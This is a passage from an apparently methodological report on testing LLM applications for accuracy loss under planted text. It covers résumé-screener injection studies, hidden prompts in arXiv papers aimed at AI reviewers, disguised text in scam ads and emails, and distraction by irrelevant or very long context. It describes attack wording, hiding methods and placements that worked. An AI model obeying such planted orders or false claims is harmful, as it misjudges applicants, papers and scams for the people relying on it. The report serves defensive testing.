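| ChatGLM3-6B | 814 | 29.18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 981 | 35.16% |
| Mistral-7B | 993 | 35.59% |

The ranking is only partly reliable. Llama, Gemma and InternLM are within two points of each other, which chance could explain if their results are treated as independent samples. The roughly ten-point gap between these three and the bottom two is much too large to be due to chance. It also separates two models of the same size, Qwen and InternLM, which both have 7 billion parameters.

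The sources are less clear about what the added text was. The paper describes it as misleading content, while Zhang and colleagues' conference slides describe two kinds: hidden information, such as invisible characters in a PDF, and redundant information, such as off-topic sentences, repeated phrases or unrelated facts. The résumé example doesn't fit either description well, because it uses sentences written to win a favourable verdict. An application might ignore unrelated facts but still be swayed by a planted recommendation, so the two need separate figures. The published results give one total per model, with no breakdown by kind of text or by scenario.

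The paper also gives little evidence for its clean baseline. Its December 2025 revision requires each clean case to be one "to which the LLM can produce a correct response". This is sensible, but the paper reports no clean scores for the six models and no check that every model could answer all 2,790 clean cases. If Mistral, for example, got only 90% of them right, 279 of its 993 wrong answers might have been wrong even without the added text. The remaining 714 would give a downgrade rate of 25.6% instead of 35.59%.

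Even if all six models did answer every clean case correctly once, the experiment has the selection problem from the screener example. The paper reports no second run of the clean inputs, so nobody can tell how many answers would have turned wrong anyway. The researchers did allow for randomness in their jailbreak tests, where they tried a refused malicious task three times before counting the application as having resisted. Running the clean half of the pairs twice would have been a comparable step here. They have said they will publish their prompts, and the models are free to download, so other researchers could easily add this control.

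The missing control probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In the screener example, just under 4% of initially correct answers were wrong on a rerun, and the chance rate for these models would have to be several times higher to explain even the lowest figure in the table. The experiment is good evidence that added text can make small open models fail at tasks they can otherwise do, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

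It is weaker still as evidence about finished applications. The models had none of the protections a developer might add, such as a filter on incoming documents, and a firm screening résumés would probably use a larger model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test internal company applications. They argue that anything built the same way will face similar risks, citing their results from 199 popular applications across four app stores, but those results cover only capability upgrades and jailbreaks.

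This matters because the paper's headline figure comes from the stores. In the abstract on the conference website, Zhang, Cui and colleagues report 178 "potentially affected applications", or 89.45%, that can perform tasks from more than 15 scenarios "or be malicious". In the full results, however, 178 is the jailbreak count alone: 46 on OpenAI's GPTs store, 47 on Coze, 47 on AgentBuilder and 38 on Poe. The abstract implies that the figure also includes every application that failed the upgrade test, but it can't. On the GPTs store, 49 applications failed that test, three more than completed a malicious task, so a combined total would be at least 181. Under either definition, the figure doesn't measure how well these applications do their own jobs, so it doesn't show that nine in ten are open to a downgrade.

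### Newer benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 supply parts of what the experiment on six models lacks. Most research on prompt injection reports an attack success rate, the share of altered inputs on which the attacker's aim is achieved. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark with long documents, also includes a control that measures how often the model does what the attacker would have wanted when nothing is planted. For email summaries by an older model, deepseek-llm-7b-chat, the rate was 2% without planted text and between 34% and 79% with it, depending on the style of the attack, so nearly all of the effect is due to the planted text. In a screening test the control rate could easily be much higher, because screeners pass some unfit applicants even when nothing is planted.

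Attack success and loss of accuracy do not always occur together. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing attacks and defences, scores them separately, using the term "utility" for performance on the user's task. Its planted text is divided equally among phishing, promotion of some content, false denials of access and false reports of technical failure. A summary with an advertisement at the end may still be good, whereas a false error message in place of the summary is a complete downgrade. Both attacks succeed, so only the utility score distinguishes them.

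A model can have a security failure with little sign of a downgrade. *INFUSE* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks by working with files and tools. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August 2025, often mistook planted instructions for a legitimate part of the job and carried them out, yet it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. Other models did worse at the user's tasks when attacked. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, completed 77.5% of them without planted text and 62.6% with it, and Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT fell from 72.5% to 60.2%.

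These drops of 12 to 15 points are a better guide to the size of a downgrade than the table for the six open models, because the clean score was measured too. They still depend on the tasks and attacks used, and agents that edit files are quite different from a screener that returns a verdict. None of these figures is for a model released in 2026. For an application that runs on a current model, they are a reason to run a paired test but not a forecast of its result.

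### Marking by another model

A test with 400 pairs produces 800 answers to mark, before any reruns. If the screener has to end each answer with "suitable" or "unsuitable", a few lines of code can mark them at almost no cost and with the same result every time. For translations and summaries, many testers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads each answer and decides whether it is right. IMDA warns that such judges can be inconsistent from run to run and may favour longer answers, and it recommends that human experts check a sample.

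The scoring method can change the result considerably. *INFUSE* includes scores from both an LLM judge and executable tests, which are small programs that check whether the work is done. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini lost 14.9 points when scored by the judge and 5.8 points (from 37.5% to 31.7%) when scored by the tests. The judge's clean score was much higher, so it had more room to fall. As a share of the clean score, the losses are much closer, at 19% and 15%. A drop in points therefore means little without the clean score and the scoring method.

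Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge in their store tests. It received each question and the application's response, and assessed whether the response addressed the question, whether it was a refusal, and how accurate it was on a scale from 0 to 10. Three volunteers, trained with ten examples each of success and failure, then reviewed 300 randomly selected judgements. They agreed with one another almost perfectly and confirmed 283 of the judgements (94.33%). Most of the errors were on tasks involving images, where the judge received only text and could accept a written description in place of the picture.

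This check is careful by the standards of the field, but it covers whether applications completed out-of-scope and malicious tasks. The paper doesn't specify who or what marked the downgrade pairs. It is also fairly easy to recognise that a translator has written a working program, but a judge needs the right answer to recognise that a fluent, well-argued verdict on a résumé is wrong. Without that answer, the judge has to screen the résumé itself, and may do so no better than the application. The tester should therefore give the judge the expert's answer and ask only whether the application's answer matches it.

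Suppose a judge makes errors at the rate the volunteers found, 17 in 300, equally often in both directions and independently for each answer. Write $e$ for that rate. The judge's marks will then show a drop of only

$$(1-2e)\,d = (1 - 0.113)\times 10 = 8.9 \text{ points}$$

when the true drop is 10. The effect on a raw count is in the opposite direction. If the application answered all 400 pairs correctly in both versions, the judge would still mark about 21 of them as right when clean and wrong when altered. A tester who reported the raw count would announce a downgrade rate of 5% for an application with no fault at all. The net drop would stay near zero, because about 21 pairs would go the other way.

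Errors that depend on the alteration are more serious because they don't cancel. If the judge reads the whole résumé, the planted text may sway it as it did the screener, and the judge will then mark the wrong verdict as right. The tester would then miss the downgrade in the cases where the attack worked best. Leaving the document out of the judge's input removes most of this risk, though some may remain if the application repeats the planted text in its reasons. A judge that scores long answers higher could cause a milder form of this error if the altered inputs lead to longer answers.

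For these reasons, an overall figure such as 94% is not enough reason to trust a judge in a paired test. The human check should cover clean and altered answers separately, and the reviewers shouldn't know which is which. In the screener example, they could read both answers in all 64 changed pairs (128 short texts), along with a random sample of the 336 pairs where the mark stayed the same. The sample is needed because if the planted text fools the judge, the resulting errors will be among those unchanged pairs.

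## Testing with text planted to change a verdict

Many LLM applications judge material written by people with a stake in the verdict. Applicants write the résumés that a screener reads, advertisers write the pages that an advertising platform checks, and researchers write the papers that an AI reviewer scores. Some of them add text meant only for the model. A paired test can measure how much that text changes the verdict. The result depends heavily on which cases the tester picks and, if the application ranks people against each other, on how many of those people added such text.

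### How planted text reaches the verdict

Suppose an applicant hides a sentence at the foot of a résumé by writing it in white on a white background. The screener's software extracts the text from the file, typically without its colour or size, so the hidden sentence looks like all the others. The model then receives it in the same input as the developer's instructions. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, attribute the model's difficulty in telling the two apart to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

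If the planted sentence is an order, it competes with the developer's instructions. A model that follows the order stops judging the applicant and returns the verdict the order specifies.

A false claim can change a model's verdict even if the model never follows instructions found in a document. A résumé screener relies on the evidence in the résumé and cannot check it with former employers, so an invented job counts as much as a real one.

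*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on protecting résumé screeners, adds a practical reason why claims may work better than orders. Many screeners first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and experience and score only those, so an invented skill can be scored but an order has no field to go into. *ResumeShield* takes this explanation from a field study of real résumés, which proposed it as a hypothesis about why applicants prefer claims but did not measure it.

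Even honest changes in presentation can affect a verdict. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers rewrote papers without changing the science, hiding anything, or giving the model instructions. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

A simple model shows why orders and claims need different test cases. Suppose the screener's reading of a résumé amounts to a score $s$, and everyone who reaches a threshold $t$ passes. A planted claim adds $\delta$ to the score. It changes the verdict only if

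$$t-\delta \le s < t$$

With a threshold of 70 and a claim worth 5 points, an applicant on 67 now passes and an applicant on 40 still fails. An order that the language model obeys replaces the score, so it works equally well for both. Real language models don't calculate a score this neatly, but a tester can check the example's two predictions, that claims mostly help applicants who were already close to passing and that obeyed orders help any applicant.

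### Which text works, and where

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four types of planted text in résumé screening. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements from 14 fields, matched each profile to the jobs it most resembled, and drew 150 candidate-job pairs. The models had to answer "no match", "potential match" or "strong match". An attack succeeded if it raised the verdict at least one step above the same model's verdict on the clean profile.

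The first type of text instructed the model to give a good verdict. The second repeated keywords from the job advertisement, and the third described invented work experience that fitted the job. The fourth stated that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. The researchers put each type in four places: the start and the end of the profile's "About" section, short fields such as the name or location, and the end of the whole résumé. They tested 12 configurations, made up of nine models, three of them at two settings each. The table gives the success rates with no defence for five of these configurations, averaged over the four places.

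| Planted text | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to give a good verdict | 17.9% | 12.6% | 39.0% | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Keywords from the advertisement | 9.2% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Invented work experience | 26.8% | 40.0% | 28.9% | 19.2% | 16.6% |
| Relaxed job requirements | 49.0% | 97.5% | 33.0% | 50.8% | 38.1% |

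Relaxed requirements worked best in nine of the 12 configurations. A tester who tried only orders would have found GPT-4o mini fairly resistant, at 12.6%, and missed a text that changed nearly every verdict. Invented experience beat the plain order in ten of the 12, which fits the argument in *ResumeShield*. But these models read the whole profile as running text, so sorting into fields can't explain this result.

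The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each type of text. The order was a single sentence, while the text about relaxed requirements was much longer, repeated itself in several formats and also included orders to treat everyone as a strong match. Its success may come from the false requirements, the orders, the length or the repetition. A tester can separate these possible causes by planting texts that differ in only one of them.

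The most dangerous place for planted text varied. The short fields were worst in six configurations, the end of the résumé in four and the start of the "About" section in two. The paper contradicts itself on this point, naming the short fields in one passage and the end of the résumé in another, and its figures support neither as a general rule. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time in the short fields and 22.4% at the end of the résumé. With GPT-4o mini, the rates were 38.8% and 50.5%. A test that uses only one place could therefore miss the worst one for the model being tested.

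### Figures that need a control

Attacks on GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, both at minimal reasoning, succeeded 82% to nearly 100% of the time for every type of text, including the keywords that barely affected most other models. Where the text was placed made almost no difference either. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training is responsible, because it concentrates on harmful outputs and a wrong verdict on a résumé is harmless in itself. But with the same training, GPT-5 mini averaged only 21% when the researchers set its reasoning to high.

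When every text works equally well in every place, that is a reason to suspect the baseline. These models may have raised many verdicts on a second run with nothing planted, or something else may have differed between the clean and altered runs. A rerun of the clean profiles would have shown whether this happened, but the paper reports none. Leaving out these two configurations lowers the average from about 41% over all 12 to about 31%.

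The paper also concludes that models generally resist better when they reason at length. Most of the evidence for this comes from GPT-5 mini, whose figure at minimal reasoning is one of the doubtful ones. OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B barely improved, averaging 30.0% at low reasoning and 28.5% at high.

Verdicts also had more room to rise on some models than on others. On 463 clean pairs, a small DeepSeek model rated 80.3% of candidates as potential or strong matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 19.9% that way. The DeepSeek model gave 34.1% of all candidates the top verdict, which planted text cannot raise. The attacks' average success rate against it was 34.8% of all candidates, or about 53% of those whose verdicts could still rise, if the test pairs resembled the 463 clean ones.

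A verdict raised by planted text may still be correct, since the verdict without it may have been too harsh. To check, the researchers asked three people with experience of hiring for software jobs to judge 61 pairs. All three agreed on only 20, and they judged 19 of those "no match". On these 19, the models accepted 5.3% of the candidates without planted text and 42.2% with it.

This is the study's closest measure of a downgrade, because the right answer is known. It also suggests that being clearly unsuitable gave little protection against these texts. But 19 pairs is a small sample, and the average again includes the two doubtful configurations. If those two behaved here as they did elsewhere, the other ten averaged about 32%.

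Mu and colleagues also tried two defences: a rule in the prompt to reject anyone who tries to cheat, and extra training on examples with foreign instructions in the data. The rule reduced attack success by 10.1 percentage points on average, the training by 15.4, and the two together by 26.3. But the rule did almost nothing against relaxed requirements (80.9% before, 80.7% after). Using both defences also lowered the acceptance rate for candidates who had planted nothing from 46.2% to 26.8%, a loss of about two in five acceptances. A defended application therefore needs a new clean score as well as a new attack score, because a screener that rejected everybody would get a perfect attack score.

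### One doctored résumé among ten, or several

Many screeners rank applicants instead of giving each a separate verdict. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ranking with pools of ten synthetic résumés and one real advertisement for an IT support job that required five years of experience. In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In the others, five candidates had ten years and five had five. The résumés shared a template, so experience was the main difference between stronger and weaker candidates.

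The researchers tested two short additions. One praised the candidate in general terms without adding any facts, and the other ordered the model to rank the candidate first. Neither changes the correct ranking, so the researchers didn't have to decide whether the model should have believed a claim. They had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rank each pool with and without the addition in 100 rounds, shuffling the résumés between rounds. The table shows the average number of places a candidate gained when only that candidate had added text, then the share of rounds in which the candidate rose.

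| Candidate with added text | Model | Praise | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 places, 86% | 4.1 places, 85% |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 places, 7% | 2.4 places, 60% |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 places, 59% | 2.0 places, 79% |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 places, 14% | 1.0 places, 49% |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 places, 41% | 6.5 places, 93% |
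| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | no gain, 7% | 2.6 places, 46% |

A candidate among ten equals starts in place 5.5 on average, so a planted text can raise its author by at most 4.5 places on average. One candidate in ten is already first, so at most 90% can rise. The gains with DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to both limits. A sentence of empty praise was usually enough to put a candidate at or near the top.

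Baxi and colleagues conclude that planted text works best among similar candidates, and their results for praise support this. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise raised a candidate 4.2 places among equals and an average of 2.2 in the mixed pool. Planted orders to the same model were an exception. Averaged over stronger and weaker candidates, they raised a candidate 4.2 places in the mixed pool, slightly more than the 4.1 among equals. Weaker candidates gained 6.5 places. If the clean ranking puts all five stronger candidates first, a weaker one starts in place 8 on average, so the average gain can be at most seven places.

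This is roughly what the threshold model predicts. Praise acted as weak evidence that often didn't outweigh five years of experience, while the order made experience nearly irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini falls in between, since it followed the order in some rounds and ignored it in others. The results cover only two models and one job, so this pattern is worth testing for but is not yet a general finding.

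The table's entry for GPT-4o-mini's candidates among equals looks odd, because they gained 0.638 places on average although only 7.4% of them rose. Those rises must have averaged at least 8.6 places out of a possible nine, so most of them were from last to first. That could be a quirk of a few résumés or a mistake. The paper's appendix also reports a difference between two averages as a test statistic. The large DeepSeek effects don't depend on either figure.

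The researchers then let several candidates in a pool add text, running 30 rounds per setting. In pools of equally matched candidates, the gain shrank steadily as more of them added text, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it was close to zero once about eight in ten had done so. With GPT-4o-mini, the gain from orders declined in the same way, while praise had little effect however many candidates used it.

Simple arithmetic predicts much of this. Suppose $k$ of ten equal candidates add text, and the model always puts them first. They occupy places 1 to $k$, an average of $(k+1)/2$, so each of them gains

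$$5.5-\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{10-k}{2}$$

places on average. One such candidate gains 4.5 places, five gain 2.5 each and eight gain only one each. The model is just as easy to manipulate in all three cases, but the candidates with planted text increasingly compete with each other.

Baxi and colleagues describe screening as more resilient when manipulation is common, but that holds only for somebody deciding whether to cheat. By the same arithmetic, $k$ cheats in the pool move each honest candidate down $k/2$ places, or half a place with one cheat and four places with eight. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model the effect on candidates who added nothing. That effect matters to an employer because those candidates may include the best person for the job.

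### Choosing close cases and filling the pool

A test set for planted text should contain unfit candidates at different distances from the requirements. Suppose a tester uses 100 near misses, who lack one of five requirements, and 100 clearly unfit candidates, who lack four. The planted claim gets 30 of the near misses passed and five of the others. A test on clearly unfit candidates alone would give a rate of 5%, and a test on near misses alone would give 30%. If near misses make up a fifth of the unfit people who really apply, the expected rate is 10%:

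$$0.2\times 30\% + 0.8\times 5\% = 10\%$$

The two groups therefore need separate results, which the tester can weight by each group's share of the application's real intake. Experts should identify near misses by counting the requirements each candidate lacks. If the tester instead relies on the application's own verdicts on inputs without planted text, some candidates will look like near misses only because the model's output happened to vary on one run.

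The difference between the groups also helps identify the cause, and different causes may need different repairs. If a text helps near misses a lot but clearly unfit candidates hardly at all, the application is probably treating it as evidence. Similar rates in both groups suggest that the model is following the text as an instruction, or at least that the text has replaced the evidence in the résumé.

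The set of planted texts should include bare praise, false facts, orders and false statements about the criteria, each tried in several places. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés. Over 90% of it contained no order, which is a reason not to concentrate on orders. Adding a harmless passage of the same length to another copy of the input helps to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the extra length.

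If the application judges each résumé separately, the number of applicants who plant text doesn't affect any one verdict. If it ranks résumés or fills a shortlist, the tester should run the same pool with no planted text and then with planted text in, for example, one, three, five and eight résumés. The tester should also vary which candidates' résumés contain the planted text, because a result might otherwise depend on one unusually persuasive résumé.

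For a shortlist, the most useful measure is how many of the candidates who belong on it still get a place. Suppose five strong and five weak candidates compete for three places. If one weak candidate adds text that always works, one strong candidate loses a place. If three weak candidates do so, no strong candidate gets a place, yet the average gain per cheat falls from seven ranks to six, which makes the second case look slightly better.

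Ranks also affect how many pools the tester needs. When one candidate rises, others must fall, so the ten results from a pool are not independent. Thirty pools of ten résumés give far less information than 300 separate pairs, so the tester should calculate the margin of error from the 30 pools.

### Hidden prompts in academic papers

Planted text in a real document shows that somebody tried to influence a model. The attempt succeeded only if an application read the text and gave a different verdict because of it. Outside researchers can usually find the text but can't see the verdict, so most reports from real use are about attempts.

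In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a public server for manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. The instructions were to write a positive review in ten papers, to recommend acceptance in three, and to do both in two. The other three papers contained a detailed outline for the review, with major strengths to praise and only trivial weaknesses to mention.

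The true number is probably higher. Authors could include the text while a paper is under review and remove it before they post the paper publicly. A search for known phrases also misses new ones. Lin found no cases on four other manuscript servers, so the practice may have been concentrated in computer science.

Some authors called the text inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds this unconvincing, because an author setting a trap could ask for something harmless and easy to recognise, while these authors all asked for a favourable review. He also notes that many of the texts were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other.

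To test whether such texts work, Collu and colleagues added five of the prompts found on arXiv to two papers that a leading AI conference had rejected, then asked GPT-4o for reviews. The prompts had no measurable effect on the scores (p = 0.83, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of an effect). A much longer text from an earlier experiment raised the scores, and texts that the researchers wrote for the test raised them further.

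The copied prompts may have failed partly because the scores had little room to rise. In a first trial, GPT-4o gave the two rejected papers average scores of 8.3 and 8 out of 10 with no planted text. A reviewer that overrates weak papers is already doing its job badly, but an attack test will make it look robust. The result also covers only one model and two papers, so it doesn't rule out that a hidden prompt influenced a real review by another model, as Collu and colleagues seem to conclude.

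The request given to the model can also affect the result. In Lin's own trial, hidden prompts did not change the output when he explicitly asked for critical comments. A test that uses a generic request for a review may therefore give a different result from one that uses the application's real system prompt. Withstanding a few well-known phrases is also weak evidence that an application resists planted text, since Collu and colleagues' purpose-written texts worked on the same model where copied ones failed.

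This report has no confirmed case of a conference accepting a paper because of hidden text. The risk isn't limited to reviewers who break the rules by using AI, because official AI reviews also exist. According to Lin, the AAAI conference gives every paper submitted for its 2026 meeting an AI-written review alongside the human ones. The AI review has no score for planted text to change directly, but a flattering review could still influence the people who read it.

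### An advertisement written for an AI checker

The best-known commercial case comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025 it reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes text hidden in the page's code. The text posed as new instructions for an AI system that checks advertisements and falsely stated that a compliance team had already approved the page.

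The page is good evidence that somebody tried to get a scam past an automated checker. Unit 42's heading calls it the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertising review, which suggests that the attempt succeeded. But Unit 42 says at the end of its account that it did not know of any confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a checker in use.

Unit 42 also grades attacks by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which ones work. It rates this one as high severity, judging by the harm it would do if it succeeded. The article recommends several of Palo Alto Networks' own products as protection. That commercial interest is a reason to keep the severity rating separate from the evidence of whether the attack worked, though not a reason to doubt that the page is real.

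### What Google found on the web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion web pages. The company first searched for phrases typical of planted instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text belonged on the page, and people checked the results. The phrase search alone would have been misleading, because most of its hits were articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

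Much of what remained was pranks, requests to keep AI systems away and guidance for summaries. The texts closest to changing a verdict told AI assistants to promote one business over others. An assistant that obeyed would give a worse recommendation, which is a downgrade if its job is to compare businesses. Google described what the texts would do if they worked but did not report how often assistants obeyed them.

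The most quoted figure from the post is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The texts it labels malicious aim to steal data or destroy files. Google puts promotional texts in a separate category, so the figure is not evidence that attempts to change verdicts are increasing.

The method is also more likely to find planted instructions than false claims. It would miss a café's page with a false statement about its garden, because the page contains none of the phrases Google searched for. The archive also lacks most social media. Google has a stake in the findings, since it makes Gemini, one of the assistants these texts might affect, and uses the post to describe how it protects Gemini.

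The security company Forcepoint published a similar report in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that identical templates on several sites were a sign of organised tools. AI News (2026) began its account of Google's findings by saying that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", although Google had found planted texts and no hijacked agents.

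### Emails that imitate harmless ones

Email filters are a natural target, because a scam that a filter classes as harmless reaches its victim. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, described two such messages in spring 2026. One was a fake renewal notice for cloud storage, with text from a real Adidas newsletter hidden in it at font size zero. The other imitated a healthcare announcement and contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

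Both cases are data injections, because the passages contained no orders to the model and the senders apparently hoped that enough innocent text would outweigh the signs of fraud. It is less certain that the senders were targeting a language model. Sublime's own analysis tool described the novel passage as an attempt to evade spam filters, and extra words can also mislead filters that don't use a language model. Bertiger and Wescott say that the more familiar kind of prompt injection, with explicit orders, makes up less than 1% of what they see.

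In June 2026, their colleagues Scholten and Filar reported a case closer to that kind in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. It involved a campaign that used fake shared documents to steal passwords. Below a large blank space, the emails contained text disguised first as technical data from the reader's browser and then as the AI's own notes. The attacker apparently wanted a scanner to treat this text as part of its own reasoning.

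Sublime flagged the messages in all three examples, so these attempts failed against its product. The examples don't show how another company's filter would have classified the messages. They also don't show how often such emails get through, at Sublime or elsewhere, because a company can most easily write about the messages it caught. Sublime sells the protection it describes, and customers who received any messages it missed would be better placed to judge that protection.

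An organisation that finds planted text in its own documents can run a test that these outside observers could not. It can run the original document through its application 20 times, remove only the planted text, and run it another 20 times. If the screener passes the applicant in 17 runs with the text and 4 without it, the text very probably works on that screener. It is a little less certain that the text changed the original decision, because the applicant might have passed that day without it. The test has to use the original file, with the system prompt and model version that were running at the time of the decision, so the organisation needs to have kept all three.

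## Testing with irrelevant text and altered characters

Planted text can spoil an answer without asking for a verdict or arguing for one. A contract summariser may miss a clause because somebody added trivia, attached 60 pages of unrelated material, or swapped a letter in a key word for one that looks the same. Zhang and colleagues published totals for six open models that don't separate these changes from planted instructions, so estimates for each kind of change have to come from other experiments, most of them on arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and coding.

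### Irrelevant sentences

Everything in a language model's input can influence each word it writes. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) compared the scores that models gave the right next word with and without extra text. Every model tested except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right word a slightly lower score after irrelevant sentences or random words. Related text sometimes helped, even when it didn't contain the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B completed a sentence about what people speak in Argentina, its top choices included "love" and "football". When a sentence about people speaking Russian in Russia came first, they included "Spanish". A tester therefore can't assume that adding a related sentence will have no effect.

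The standard early experiment comes from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). Shi, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems, which sharply reduced the accuracy of the models of that time. Solving each problem several times and taking the most common answer helped, as did telling the model to ignore irrelevant information.

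Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built arithmetic problems from diagrams showing how quantities depend on one another, which let them control exactly how much irrelevant material each problem contained. The irrelevant material led models to choose wrong steps and to make more arithmetic mistakes. If an application logs its working, a tester can check which kind of error occurred, for example whether a summariser got a deadline wrong because it used an irrelevant date or because it miscalculated from the right one.

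Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model on any maths problem. They took 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3 had solved and used another model to add text to each one, allowing up to 20 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-V3 got 574 of the altered problems wrong. Of these, 114 also misled DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

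People then checked the altered problems. About 60% still had their original meaning, and R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly. If these shares hold for all 114, only about 55 were real failures.

The researchers chose three sentences to test further on 225 problems: advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question that suggests a particular number as the answer. They ran each version six times on R1 and on a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of the rate without it.

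| Added sentence | R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving money | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Question suggesting a number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

In this table, the cat sentence has no effect on R1 and a small effect on the other model, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The question suggesting a number worked best on R1, but it isn't really irrelevant, since it proposes an answer. In one geometry problem with the answer 61, R1 answered 175, the number in the planted question, and its working included that suggestion as a reason.

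The combined figure of 3.0 is weaker evidence than it looks. R1 got 1.5% of the problems wrong without any added text and 4.5% wrong with at least one of the three sentences. But three sentences give the model three chances to fail. If they had no effect at all, and errors were independent, the share of problems with at least one error would be

$$1-(1-0.015)^3 = 4.4\%$$

For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% that Rajeev and colleagues measured. Errors probably recur on the same hard problems, so chance alone would produce somewhat less than 8.2%. Still, a fair comparison would have given the model three attempts at the clean problems too.

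The advice about saving money is therefore the study's best evidence that irrelevant text affects a reasoning model. It raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to about 2.6%, or roughly one extra wrong answer per 100 problems. For OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, the paper reports longer answers but no error rates. Reasoning models thus seem much harder to distract than the models of 2023, at least on mathematics. However, R1 dates from early 2025, so a current model needs its own test.

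### Great length

Part of the explanation for the effect of length is attention, the calculation by which a model decides how much weight each earlier token gets. The weights add up to 100%, so extra tokens compete with the relevant ones. Suppose $k$ relevant tokens each have a score of $a$ and $n$ irrelevant ones each have a score of $b$. The relevant tokens then get a share of

$$\frac{k e^{a}}{k e^{a}+n e^{b}}$$

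If 100 relevant tokens each score 5 points higher than the padding, they receive 94% of the attention when there are 1,000 tokens of padding and 33% when there are 30,000. A real model makes many such calculations in parallel, and some can give padding almost no weight, so the example illustrates only the direction of the effect.

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg gave models the same question with padding of different lengths, types and positions. The models' reasoning got worse at lengths far below the maximum they accept, possibly because they couldn't find the relevant passage.

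Du, Tian and colleagues tested that explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They put the facts of a problem first, then padding, then the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems padded to 30,000 tokens, or very roughly 22,000 English words. Yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

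The two small open models tested still lost accuracy when the padding was blank space instead of text from essays. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that $x_2$ was 100, then output that it didn't have the value of $x_2$. Moving the facts next to the question didn't prevent the loss.

Finally, the researchers masked the padding so that the model couldn't attend to it, and it only increased the distance between the facts and the question. Accuracy still fell, so competition for attention can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suspect that training leaves models biased towards certain positions in the text.

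But their title overstates the role of length in one case. The table compares the percentage-point losses of Mistral-7B, the other small model, on school arithmetic.

| Tokens of padding | Essays | Masked padding |
|---|---|---|
| 3,750 | 21.3 | 2.1 |
| 7,500 | 27.2 | 4.8 |
| 15,000 | 29.0 | 8.2 |

The comparison is rough because the clean scores differed (70.6% and 64.5%), but it suggests that at these lengths the content of the padding caused most of the drop in score. Llama's results on coding problems suggest the opposite, since its score fell by 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens and by only 19.4 with the same amount of blank space. Masking may create a kind of input that wasn't in the model's training data.

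Larger commercial models mostly held up better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school arithmetic and 1.0 on general knowledge, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on arithmetic. Anthropic's Claude was the exception, falling from 82.2% to 14.6% on general knowledge. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so many of Claude's replies were probably refusals or in a form the scoring program couldn't read. The paper also gives identical results for Claude on two tasks, which looks like a printing error.

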